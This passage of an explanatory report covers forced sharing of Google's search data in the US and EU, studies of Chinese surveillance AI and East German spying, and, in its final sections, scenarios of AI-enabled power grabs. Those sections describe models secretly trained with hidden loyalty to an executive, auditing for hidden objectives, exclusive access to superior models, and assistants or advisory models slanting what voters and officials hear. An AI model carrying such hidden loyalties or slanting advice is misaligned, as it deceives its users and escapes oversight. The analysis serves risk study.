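This evidence is mixed on claim C, that advancing AI enlarges an informational advantage. ChatGPT drew more than a billion queries a day without Google's click records, so for some questions AI made those records less important. But a chatbot has to look up current facts, and a company with a good search engine has an advantage in doing so. To stop Google from extending its dominance in search to AI, Mehta let AI companies qualify for the data if their products answer questions on a wide range of topics from public information. He named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that would have no trouble requalifying each year.

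AI companies may use the shared data to improve their products, but they may not train language models on the search results they buy from Google. The court may also limit "grounding", which means having a model base its answer on material it has just looked up. In November 2026 the technical committee told the court that Google could supply results to AI companies while blocking grounding, according to Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*. If the court adopts this limit, a chatbot might be able to display Google's results but not write an answer from them, which would make the results much less useful to AI companies.

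### Arguments over forced sharing

Google's strongest objection concerns privacy. Someone who searches for their own name and a disease can be easy to identify even after Google removes the account details. Mehta agreed that the data would probably contain highly sensitive information even after privacy protection. Google (2025) argued in a court brief that letting recipients sell or pass on the data would violate users' privacy and defeat the purpose of the remedy. The plaintiffs replied that a search company might need to share data with a partner, such as an AI developer. Mehta banned resale and sharing but let recipients ask the committee or the court for an exception.

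Google also argued that sharing would expose its intellectual property. The U.S. Department of Justice called these claims exaggerated and said that sharing the index data would not create an undue risk of competitors reverse engineering Google's methods. Mehta excluded algorithms and ranking signals, which reduced this risk but also reduced what a competitor can learn.

A third objection is that competitors will rely on Google's work instead of doing their own. Google complains in its appeal that the court is making it prop up its rivals, as Koenig (2026) reports in *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*. Mehta's falling limit on purchased results responds to this objection, since a competitor that built nothing of its own would have less to offer each year. He also refused to make Google sell its results at marginal cost, a price that would have undercut other companies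 that sell search results. But in Hagiu and Wright's model, a firm that must share what it learns has less reason to compete for new users, and the limit does not address that effect.

Supporters of data sharing argue that fines have not worked. IT-Online reports that the European Commission has fined Google more than €8.2 billion since 2017 and that Google has appealed against every fine. Wolfgang Oels, who runs the search engine Ecosia, says that only a change in Google's behaviour or structure can end a monopoly. Ecosia would benefit from the data, but his argument doesn't depend on that, because a fine doesn't give competitors any of Google's click records.

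### The appeal and the preparations

Google's central argument on appeal is that it won its market position fairly. *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (MediaPost, 2026) quotes the company as writing, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." The appeals court has scheduled oral argument for January 2027, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026).

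Preparations for sharing the data have continued slowly in the meantime. In spring 2026 the two sides were still arguing over how much Google could see of what other companies told the technical committee. Companies that apply for the data have to explain how they plan to compete with Google, so this access could have shown Google its competitors' plans.

Mehta mostly sided with the plaintiffs in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* of 29 May 2026. Google may see the information behind a decision to certify a competitor only if it believes in good faith that it needs the information to decide whether to object. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has also told the court that enforcers' proposed measures go beyond the remedies order. As of late November 2026, no public report described a competitor receiving the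 American data.

### The European route

Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on very large platforms, has required Google to share search data whether or not it has broken competition law. Google offered competitors a dataset that almost nobody bought, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026). Google released the data once a quarter, a quarter late, so the records were on average four and a half months old. The only location the dataset gave was the country.

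The dataset's privacy rule did more damage, because it removed more than 90% of distinct searches. Google included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The Cliqz experiment found that extra data help mainly with rare searches, so the common searches left in Google's dataset were the least useful to competitors.

On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified what Google must do instead. It rejected Google's privacy method, its plan to charge what the data were worth and its attempt to exclude AI chatbots. The decision imposes no fine because it specifies how Google must comply, not whether Google has complied (European Commission, 2026). AI companies may use the data for grounding but not to train general models, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*.

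| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the duty | Google broke antitrust law | The law imposes it on very large platforms |
| User data | Data behind GLUE and RankEmbed | Ranking, query, click and view data, with locations by small region |
| Frequency | At least two deliveries | Daily records |
| Duration | Six years | Five years of access |
| Price | Marginal cost | Based on the cost of sharing |
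| Grounding by AI companies | The committee says that Google can block it in purchased results | Allowed |
| Status in late 2026 | Preparations continue during the appeal | Sharing must begin in January 2027 |

Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the European rules would expose private searches to unfamiliar companies, "risk business trade secrets, and endanger national security", according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). Google will be able to check whether a recipient poses serious security or data-protection risks before sharing data with it (Pala, *EU orders Google to open Android AI features, share search data*, 2026).

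Others feared that the rules would give competitors too little. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), a research centre, called the Commission's draft an important first step but asked for changes to its scope, its anonymisation and how Google would deliver the data. According to Search Engine Land, the Commission can amend the measures after outside evaluations and privacy reviews.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets people and businesses obtain the data their connected devices generate and pass them to a company of their choice. For example, a farmer can have a tractor's records sent to an independent mechanic. Very large platforms covered by the Digital Markets Act, such as Google, cannot receive data this way. A similar right would do little for a search engine, which learns from the data of millions of users.

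### What the remedies could prove

If a small search engine started receiving European data in 2027 and its results for rare searches matched Google's within a year, that would be good evidence that a shortage of data had been holding it back. It would support a limited form of claim B, in which a data advantage lasts until a regulator forces the owner to share. Similar progress in the United States would be harder to interpret, because competitors there would also be buying Google's results and bidding for one-year default contracts.

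A recipient could separate the effects by running the same algorithm on the same searches with and without the new records, as Cliqz did with its own data. Another test would be possible if a privacy rule withheld data on searches made by fewer than, say, 30 people. Searches made by 31 people should be about as hard to answer as searches made by 29, so if results improved only for the first group, the new data would be the likely cause.

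Market share is a poor measure of success because, as Allcott and colleagues found, search users respond only weakly to better results. Share could stay the same whether the data were useless or they helped but few people noticed. A fall in Google's share would be ambiguous too if people were moving to chatbots.

Disappointing results would not refute claim B either. Google might remove too many rare searches to protect privacy, the American deliveries might be too old to help, or a recipient might lack the engineers to use the data. A failure would be most informative if a capable competitor received fresh, detailed records of rare searches and its search results still did not improve. That would suggest that Google's lead comes mainly from its engineering, and that claim A is weaker in search than Mehta believed.

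## Studies of governments that hold privileged data

A court and a regulator had to make Google share its search records. Governments hold records that no company could collect, such as footage from police cameras, and can choose which firms may use them. Governments can also use these records themselves, so claim D, that an informational advantage becomes power, also applies to a state's power over its citizens. Economists have studied both uses most closely in China, where police forces hire private firms to search their footage for faces.

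### Police footage and commercial software

A firm that learns to match faces across a city's street cameras for the police might reuse the footage, or the system it trained, to follow shoppers around a department store. The police lose nothing, because data are nonrival. But the firm's engineers can't write police software and shop software at the same time, so a police contract could also reduce what the firm makes for other customers.

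Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested which effect is larger. They identified 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI and searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those firms. About 1,100 had won at least one. One contract, signed with a police department in Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

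Government contracts also bring money, reputation and useful contacts, so comparing firms with and without contracts would not isolate the value of data. Beraja and colleagues instead compared police contracts with one another. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture, an administrative area below the province, had bought more high-resolution cameras per resident than most others, and data-scarce otherwise. They then measured whether a firm's output of new software changed more after a data-rich first police contract than after a data-scarce one. This comparison cancels out fixed differences between firms and anything that all police contracts provide.

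Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, a 20% gain over their earlier level. They also released 2.9 more government products, a 52% gain. The commercial estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. Firms with data-scarce contracts also increased their commercial output, by about 5.8 products, so the additional data account for only about a quarter of the 7.7-product gain at firms with data-rich contracts. The full contribution of data could be larger, since even a prefecture with few cameras gives a firm some footage.

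Firms with data-rich contracts were older and had already written more software, so they may simply have been better firms. But the two groups' output had moved in parallel before the contracts, and controlling for age, funding and earlier output barely changed the estimate. The result also held for firms whose first contract came from outside their home province, where they probably had fewer political connections.

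The measure of data is the weakest part of the study. Beraja and colleagues counted cameras, but they could not see what footage a firm received or whether the firm trained on it. They also counted registered products rather than sales, and relied on a text-sorting program that identified a product's intended customer correctly about 72% of the time. The study is still some of the best support outside search and shopping for claim A, that more data give better products, because it follows many firms and the extra data came from outside those firms.

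An earlier version, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), models the effects of a surveillance state's demand for AI. In the model, this demand may unintentionally raise growth, but it also steers inventors towards what the police want, takes resources from other work and infringes civil liberties. Giving firms government data may be justified if the data have many uses and raise few privacy concerns.

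### Do the purchases prevent protest?

Police forces buy more equipment where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore show the most protest in the places with the most facial recognition, even if the technology reduced protest.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues first studied the purchases. They combined the procurement records with 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of events extracted from news articles. When a prefecture had one standard deviation more unrest than usual in a quarter (about 18 more incidents, where the average was 2.4), its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and the effect faded afterwards, so the police seem to have been reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

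A factory closure, however, might lead to both protests and a new police budget. To exclude such shared causes, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. Thunder over a city on a day of unrest elsewhere in China can affect whether its residents protest, but has no other obvious effect on whether the police buy software months later. Using only the unrest that the weather predicted, they estimated an effect of 0.35 to 0.38. That figure depends partly on a random split of the sample, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24. This is close to the simpler comparison's estimate of 0.2, which is probably more reliable.

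They then tested whether prefectures that already had more police AI saw less unrest in weather that usually brings it.

| What the local government had already bought | Effect of one standard deviation more on the unrest that such weather brings |
|---|---|
| Facial-recognition AI for the police | Cuts it by about a quarter |
| Police AI together with high-resolution cameras | Cuts it by about half |
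| High-resolution cameras alone | No detectable reduction |
| Facial-recognition AI for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | No detectable reduction |

The last row is a check on the method. If well-run prefectures both bought more technology and had fewer protests, AI in hospitals and schools would also appear to prevent protest.

The rows on cameras bear on claim C, that advancing AI enlarges an informational advantage. Footage that nobody had the staff to watch was of little use to the police until they had software to search it. Few other studies show as directly that AI can make private records more valuable to the organisation that holds them, though each prefecture chose how much of each technology to buy.

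That choice also limits the main finding, because a prefecture that bought more police AI may have tightened control in other ways. Past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' chances of promotion did not explain the result. The estimate for police AI without cameras is only marginally significant in its simplest form, but becomes more significant once the researchers control for population. News coverage of protests might also have fallen without a fall in protests themselves. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that they found similar effects for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

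The suppliers also benefited. After winning its first police contract in a prefecture with above-median recent unrest, a firm released about 10 more products over two years, a gain of 49%, and became roughly three times as likely to start exporting. Firms that never won contracts suffered no detectable harm. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which a government seeking control funds better technology, which then strengthens its control.

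### Exports of surveillance AI

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) used company announcements and news reports to compile 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 and the United States 215. Among the 100 largest economies, the two countries' customers differed on average.

| Importing countries | Average deals with China | Average deals with the United States |
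|---|---|---|
| 48 strong democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 52 weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Weak democracies and autocracies tend to be poorer, and they may buy from China for reasons unrelated to surveillance. So Beraja and colleagues compared these deals with trade in 16 other categories of advanced goods. Relative to those goods, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or an autocracy than to a strong democracy. The figure hardly changed when they controlled for Chinese aid. The equivalent figure for the United States was indistinguishable from zero.

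Weak democracies and autocracies were also more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of greater unrest at home. Their imports had not been rising beforehand, and the pattern did not appear for other advanced goods or in strong democracies, so unrest probably prompted the purchases, as it did inside China.

In the same periods, these countries' elections became less fair by measures such as harassment of the opposition and bias in the media. The imports may not have caused the decline, because a government that has decided to rig an election has reason both to buy cameras and to harass its opponents, and it would harass them even without the cameras.

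The dataset also depends on what companies choose to announce, and American firms may prefer not to publicise sales to autocrats. Beraja and colleagues got similar results when they left the United States out of the comparison. They knew the value of only about 5% of deals, so the number of deals is a poor measure of how much surveillance a country bought. A signed contract also doesn't mean that the system was ever used.

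### What dense surveillance cost East Germany

Facial recognition is too new for its long-run effects on a society to be known, but East Germany's older surveillance system offers some evidence. By the 1980s about 1% of East Germans were unofficial informers for the Stasi, the secret police. They kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measures the harm done by Stasi spying by comparing people in neighbouring East German counties on either side of a district border, after Germany reunified in 1990. East Germany ran nearly everything from Berlin, so these counties had lived under the same laws. But each Stasi district office was responsible for its own territory, and some recruited far more informers than others, so the density of spying often differed across the border.

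A county might have had more informers because its people were already rebellious or suspicious, so Lichter and colleagues predicted each county's informer density from the average in the rest of its district. That average depended on the district office's habits, not the county's own mood. Suppose one county has 12 informers per thousand people, the other counties in its district average 11, and those across the district border average 7. The method uses the gap between 11 and 7 and ignores anything peculiar to the first county.

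One standard deviation more spying, equal to over a third of the average density, had the following effects after reunification:

- Trust in strangers was 0.1 standard deviations lower.
- Monthly income was €84 lower.
- The share of time people spent unemployed was 1.4 percentage points higher.

People in heavily watched counties were also less likely to be self-employed and less inclined to vote. The loss of trust came before the economic losses, which is consistent with distrust causing them. Lower educational attainment seems to explain much of the economic gap. The estimates grew as the method became stricter, whereas spurious estimates usually shrink. The journal version, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), also finds lasting damage to trust.

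These figures compare more and less heavily watched parts of one police state, so they miss any harm that all East Germans suffered. They may also be a poor guide to the effects of cameras. An informer was often a friend, and discovering the betrayal could teach someone not to trust friends in general, which a camera does not do.

The two systems also differ in how many people they need. The Stasi depended on well over 100,000 citizens agreeing to inform. Chinese police forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. A government that needs fewer people to watch the population has fewer people who might refuse to help, which matters in scenarios where someone uses AI to seize power.

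### The autocrat's information problem

Hayek argued that a central office could never gather the local knowledge it needed. Autocrats have a further difficulty because people who fear punishment hide bad news. Officials exaggerate harvests, and citizens tell pollsters they are content.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI could remove the disadvantage of central control. He reasoned that democracies did better in the twentieth century partly because no central office could process all the information it received, so it made sense to spread decisions among many people. Machine learning reverses this advantage because it works better when more data are in one place. A government that forced a billion people to hand over their genetic and medical records could train better algorithms than a country that let people keep them private. The BRCA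 laboratories, which could not compel anyone to share data, had to build such a record by persuasion.

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, that democracies learn about their mistakes from elections, journalists and protesters. An autocrat who silences these sources and turns to AI, they argued, trains it on the remaining data, which fear and censorship have already distorted. The system may then make the ruler's errors seem scientifically supported, and the resulting policies produce more distorted data.

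Their objection is statistical. Suppose 30% of a province is angry with the government, but half of the angry people say they are satisfied. A survey of 1,000 people will find that about 15% are angry, give or take a couple of points. A survey of a million will also find about 15%, with almost no random error. More data reduce random error but not a bias in the answers themselves, so a ruler with the larger survey will be more confident in an estimate that is still about half the true figure.

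The dispute therefore depends on what a government wants to know. People can lie to a pollster much more easily than they can hide their faces from every camera on the way to work. Police can use facial recognition to identify who attended a protest, and fear does little to distort that record. But a ruler can't use it to learn whether a pension reform is working or why people are angry. The medical data in Harari's example are also hard to falsify, although patients who expect punishment may avoid the clinic.

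*AI-tocracy* supports Harari on control but does not test whether rulers become better informed. Greater control may even leave them less informed. Beraja and colleagues cite an argument that news of local unrest helps China's central government discover what its local officials are hiding. If facial recognition stops people from protesting, the regime would be safer in the short term, but for years afterwards it would lack one of the signals that a local official is corrupt.

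A decisive test would need a subject on which accurate figures eventually become available. For example, researchers could obtain a government's AI forecasts of crop yields or epidemic deaths and check them later against satellite images or burial records. They would compare regions where censorship had tightened with regions where it had not. If Harari is right, forecasts should improve as the central government gathers more data, even under heavy censorship. If Farrell, Newman and Wallace are right, forecasts should get worse on subjects that people are afraid to discuss and stay accurate on harmless ones. An autocracy is unlikely to release such forecasts, but leaked records or the archives of a fallen regime might contain them.

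The 2025 export study also finds that governments well beyond China seek surveillance AI when they face unrest, so they evidently expect it to help. The study doesn't measure what governments learn from the technology, and its data on deals end in 2021, before language models could summarise millions of complaints and officials' reports. Such models would make these distorted written sources easier to use but wouldn't correct the distortions.

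### Watching and cutting off other states

Governments can also use information against one another. Farrell and Newman named this "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article. Many international networks run through a few hubs, because it is simplest to connect where everyone else already has. Akimitsu's review of economic statecraft summarises how a state with legal authority over a hub can gather information from the traffic passing through it (the "panopticon effect") and deny an adversary access to it (the "chokepoint effect").

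Their best-known example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative through which more than 11,000 banks and other institutions send each other payment instructions. Each bank needs only a connection to SWIFT, not one to every other bank. SWIFT doesn't move the money itself, but a bank that can't use it has great difficulty making payments abroad.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT records to trace the financing of terrorism. The public learned of the programme in 2006. In 2012, after strong American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European Union sanctions. It reconnected many of them under the 2015 nuclear agreement, then suspended some again in 2018 when the United States restored its own sanctions. In 2022 the European Union required SWIFT to cut off several large Russian banks.

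The two uses, watching payments and disconnecting banks, interfere with each other. Watching is nonrival because reading a payment instruction doesn't stop the payment, so the state can continue for as long as the target stays connected. Disconnecting a bank ends the traffic the state could watch and warns other governments of the risk of relying on the hub. Russia and China have built their own payment-messaging systems, but a bank gains little from joining one until its foreign partners have joined too. The hub's advantage can therefore last for decades, which is consistent with claim B, although disconnecting banks weakens it.

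Legal authority over a system matters as much as the technology. SWIFT's members own it, but American and European officials could compel it to act because it falls within their legal reach. Akimitsu applies the same reasoning to AI's physical inputs, where a country that dominates the refining of a mineral exercises its power by refusing export licences. A country that dominates gallium refining can only cut off supply, but one that hosts an AI model used by foreign companies over the internet could in principle also monitor them, since it might demand customers' prompts as well as order the developer to stop serving them.

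### Data as a national resource

China has gone furthest in treating data as an economic input that the state should manage. In 2020 its leaders listed data as a factor of production alongside land, labour, capital and technology. A December 2022 policy avoided the question of who owns data by dividing the rights to it, so that one organisation may hold a dataset, another may process it and a third may sell products made from it. A National Data Administration opened in October 2023 to oversee the system, and since January 2024 Chinese companies have been able to record data as assets in their accounts.

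Dividing the rights to data could reduce the hoarding that Jones and Tonetti predict when firms own it, because a hospital could keep its scans and still license several firms to learn from them. But the holder needs a reason to grant licences. Beraja and colleagues note that Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. Much therefore depends on officials there. Some local governments now authorise chosen operators to develop products from public records. If a city licenses only one operator, that operator may gain the same kind of hold over its customers that Equifax has over lenders.

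The United States has concentrated on scientific data. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for large, high-quality scientific datasets that AI systems can use. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific datasets with the national laboratories' computing power and train models for research. The order calls for security and intellectual property rules rather than simply publishing the data. A university with access and a start-up without it would be in much the same position as Chinese firms with and without police contracts.

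Another order, from March 2025, directs federal agencies to share unclassified records with one another and remove barriers between their databases, in order to find waste and fraud. Linking tax, benefit and immigration files can expose false claims, but it can also give officials a detailed picture of someone they dislike. By the standard in Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman's 2021 model, sharing measurements of storms and crystals is easy to justify because they have many uses and don't put anyone's privacy at risk. Linked personal files also have many uses, but sharing them does put privacy at risk.

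## Scenarios in which an informational lead becomes political power

Records and cameras help governments keep power they already hold. Some writers describe how a small group might use AI to take power, or how the owners of AI might stop needing everybody else. Neither has happened yet, so these accounts are reasoned conjecture. A reader can still test each step by asking whether it would work for someone with plenty of AI labour, computing power and money but no information that others lacked. If it would, the step doesn't support claim D, that an informational advantage becomes power.

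Estimates of how likely the scenarios are also rest on judgement. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at about 10%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. That would be about 0.35% a year if the risk were constant, but there are no past cases to check the estimate against.

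### Three informational advantages

Arguments about AI and political power often treat three informational advantages as one. A developer knows what its unreleased models can do. A company that runs a chatbot or an email service can see its users' private data. And a company whose assistant or news feed reaches millions of people shapes what they read.

A developer that wants a government to approve a merger could have three informational advantages. It knows how good its next model is, so it can sign contracts before its suppliers realise what those contracts are worth. Its users' chats might reveal that a minister's adviser is worried about job losses. Its assistant could describe the merger favourably to everyone who asks. A start-up with no customers could have only the first advantage, while a social network with no AI laboratory could have only the other two. The advantages also need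 different remedies, since publishing test results would reduce the developer's advantage over its suppliers but would not protect the adviser's chats.

Private data, the subject of most economic models of information, play a small part in these scenarios. Such data would help someone tailor a message to a particular legislator, and they matter for surveillance. Otherwise, the scenarios depend on secret knowledge of AI systems or influence over what people read, or they require no informational advantage.

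### Seizing institutions

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three routes to that outcome. The first is a power grab, in which someone uses AI to take control of existing institutions. The second is through economic forces, where someone becomes rich enough to influence or bypass those institutions. The third is what the profile calls epistemic interference, where most people lose the ability to understand events and act together. 80,000 Hours worries most about combinations of these, since wealth buys influence over information and a confused public is easier to rule. It reports that the experts it consulted disagree about which route matters most.

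A power grab used to need many helpers. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the post that launched a blog by OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, writes that rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers who were willing to cooperate. He expects that AI may end this dependence. (Ball gives his own view, not OpenAI's.)

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a leader might use AI to seize power. An army could replace soldiers with robots that obey one leader even when the orders are illegal. The takeover need not be secret. In one example, a popular president demands that AI systems throughout the government put his directives first, and he gets his way despite a media outcry and resignations. He needs capable AI, legal authority and a court that doesn't stop him.

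Their second possibility depends on secrecy. The head of an AI company has its AI researchers train the next model to serve him secretly while appearing to serve its users. That model helps build its successor and passes on the loyalty, until a system descended from it controls military equipment. The plan would fail if a buyer could prove that the loyalty existed.

Whether auditors could find a hidden loyalty depends on what they are allowed to examine. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model did not. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought hiding a loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult, because the work would take many skilled people. They expect this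 obstacle to disappear once AI does the research, since fewer people would witness it.

#### Exclusive access

In the last scenario, a few people keep to themselves a model that outperforms experts at strategy, weapons design or hacking. They might use it to take over an army's automated weapons or to secretly build their own. Controlling a fraction of the armed forces could be enough to seize power, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

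Davidson and colleagues estimate how much labour such a group might command. They start from a forecast that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers. The size of this workforce depends on chips, but information affects its quality, because rivals may not know how to train an equally good model. Secrecy also helps the group, because opponents can't prepare for a capability they haven't heard of.

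Access to the best AI models could narrow. The number of leading developers may fall as costs rise, as automated research widens the gaps between them, or as a government merges the laboratories into one project. Within a developer, managers may bar most staff from dangerous models for good safety reasons while chief executives exempt themselves. Researchers need the best models today, but they would lose access if AI replaced them.

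*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) includes a similar case, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next system and begin to pursue personal aims. It also describes an unintended transfer of power, in which a government comes to depend on advanced AI for critical operations. This could happen without anyone hiding knowledge or plotting to take power.

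Someone with a temporary lead would still have to make it last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways to do this. One is to secure rare-earth minerals or sites for power stations before others see their importance, just as Hirshleifer thought the inventor of the cotton gin could have bought land suited to cotton. This takes a great deal of money and knowledge that others lack, which has to stay secret only until the contracts are signed. The others are filing patents on an unprecedented scale, which takes AI labour, and shaping regulation, which takes influence.

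### Wealth without workers

One economic route to power that 80,000 Hours describes is for a company or country to outgrow the rest of the world. No company today earns as much as 1% of world output. If one reached 1% and then grew at 30% a year while everyone else grew at 3%, it would produce half of world output after about 20 years and 99% after about 40. To sustain that growth, the company would have to keep its competitors from copying its methods for decades. 80,000 Hours calls these economic possibilities "quite speculative".

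*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil, in a scenario that doesn't require any single company to win. A government that taxes its citizens' work gains from building schools and roads because the citizens then earn more, but a government that relies on oil revenue gains little from either. Drago and Laine expect taxes on AI companies to replace taxes on people, and suggest watching public accounts for signs of this. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

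The history of oil states only partly supports the comparison. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both autocracies with resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109. The political scientists whom Drago and Laine quote argue that rulers' first priority is staying in power, so they spend on welfare when neglect would threaten their rule. Resource income therefore allows rulers to neglect their people but doesn't force them to.

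Drago and Laine reply that AI would be a stronger curse than oil, because it could also replace the soldiers and officials a ruler depends on, and because it keeps improving and never runs out. The outcome then depends on whether citizens could still threaten a government that didn't need their work. They might vote it out, if elections survived. Surveillance would weaken protest, as it seems to have done in China, and this is the only part of the scenario that requires an informational advantage.

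#### Carvalho's worst case

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, deliberately studies a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He is unusually clear about which parts of his account require a moat, meaning protection from competitors.

In one scenario, governments competing with China exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, finance them and favour a few winners. Those companies buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and software firms, and their customers become dependent on them. If a firm replaced its clerks with AI for $1 million a year, and going back to human staff would cost $4 million a year, the few good suppliers could act together to raise the price to almost $4 million. They could also punish a company or country by cutting it off, or by secretly giving it a worse service, which the customer would find hard to prove. Secretly degrading the service depends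 on an informational lead, because the customer must not know about it, whereas cutting a customer off requires only that it has no alternative.

This part of the scenario assumes that the best AI will continue to need heavy spending and proprietary knowledge. Carvalho thought this assumption had become less certain after January 2025, when DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, apparently built at modest cost. Cheap models would weaken the developers, though he thinks companies selling applications built on them might still grow very large.

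Carvalho's account of how democracy breaks down doesn't depend on a moat. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites accepted wider voting rights and welfare states partly because strikes and revolts threatened them. Once machines do the work, strikes no longer halt production. Carvalho imagines a wealthy family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then farm, cook and build for the household. The family no longer sells cars or pays wages, so the state has little left to tax.

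He adds that people's skills may decline. A student who reads that AI outperforms 85% of competitive programmers may decide not to learn programming. AI could then outperform 95% of the next generation without improving. Such a decline would make people more dependent on AI even if every model were free and public.

Voters would probably have years to tax the robots or their makers. Carvalho answers that the change may come through small adjustments that each provoke little opposition, and that AI entertainment and surveillance would discourage dissent. He does not estimate how likely this is.

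### Interfering with what people know

Epistemic interference depends on information more than the other routes, and 80,000 Hours calls it the least studied. Some of it could happen without a plan, for example if AI companies and governments keep their work secret, or if events move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. Some would be deliberate, such as lobbying that AI tailors to each legislator.

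An AI assistant could give voters biased advice because of an executive's order or because of training that nobody checked. Suppose 40% of voters in a two-party election consult the same assistant, and a slight slant in its answers changes the mind of one in fifty of them. Then 0.8% of all voters switch sides and the margin moves by 1.6 percentage points, enough to decide a close election.

80,000 Hours was unsure how persuasive AI would become. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-argued debating champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is good evidence that AI can persuade people, but voters usually hear from more than one side, and an opponent can use the same tool.

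80,000 Hours also gives an invented example that combines all three routes, in which a company called Apex AI gains political power without needing to stage a coup. Apex is the first company to automate AI research. The American government then puts all AI development under a council. Apex gains three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems and AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power used for AI, the council's models forecast economic collapse. People ask their own AI assistants, most of which come from the merging companies, and hear that the merger is in the national interest.

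Apex gets its seats through a technical lead, and the merger would bring it computing power. But the president loses because nobody else can tell that the forecasts are slanted. If the council had also bought forecasts from an independent developer with a comparable model, it would have had reason to be suspicious.

### Which steps depend on information

The table sorts the main steps by what they require.

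| Step | Does it need an informational lead? | What else it needs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace soldiers or officials with AI that obeys one leader | No, the leader can do it openly | AI labour and legal authority | Davidson and colleagues |
| Hide a loyalty in models that others will buy | Yes, buyers and auditors must not find it | Control of the training | Davidson and colleagues |
| Run millions of AI workers | Only if the training method is secret | Chips and money | Davidson and colleagues |
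| Buy minerals or power sites cheaply | Yes, until the sale | Money | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Live on taxes from AI companies and neglect citizens | No | AI labour | Drago and Laine |
| Cut off a customer or a country | No | A model that the customer can't replace | Carvalho |
| Suppress dissent through surveillance | Yes, access to people's data or footage | Cameras and software | Carvalho |
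| Slant the advice that people receive | Yes, users must not notice | An assistant that many people use | 80,000 Hours |

Disclosure would hinder the scenarios that involve hidden loyalty, cheap purchases and slanted advice, because each fails when the other side knows the truth. It would do little about a president with obedient robots or a government that no longer depends on wage earners for revenue. Addressing those risks would take limits on who may command AI, or a wider distribution of the income it earns.

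### What had happened by 2026

Some early steps in these scenarios resemble events that have already happened. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model much better at hacking than earlier ones, so that they could strengthen their defences before a wider release. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this scheme, called Glasswing, sets a useful precedent but lets a few private actors decide who receives strategically important technology and who can prepare against it. The restriction is weak evidence that anyone is moving towards a power grab, because a cautious developer would restrict such a model whatever its ambitions. But it shows that a private company can hold a capability of interest to governments and choose who gets access to it.

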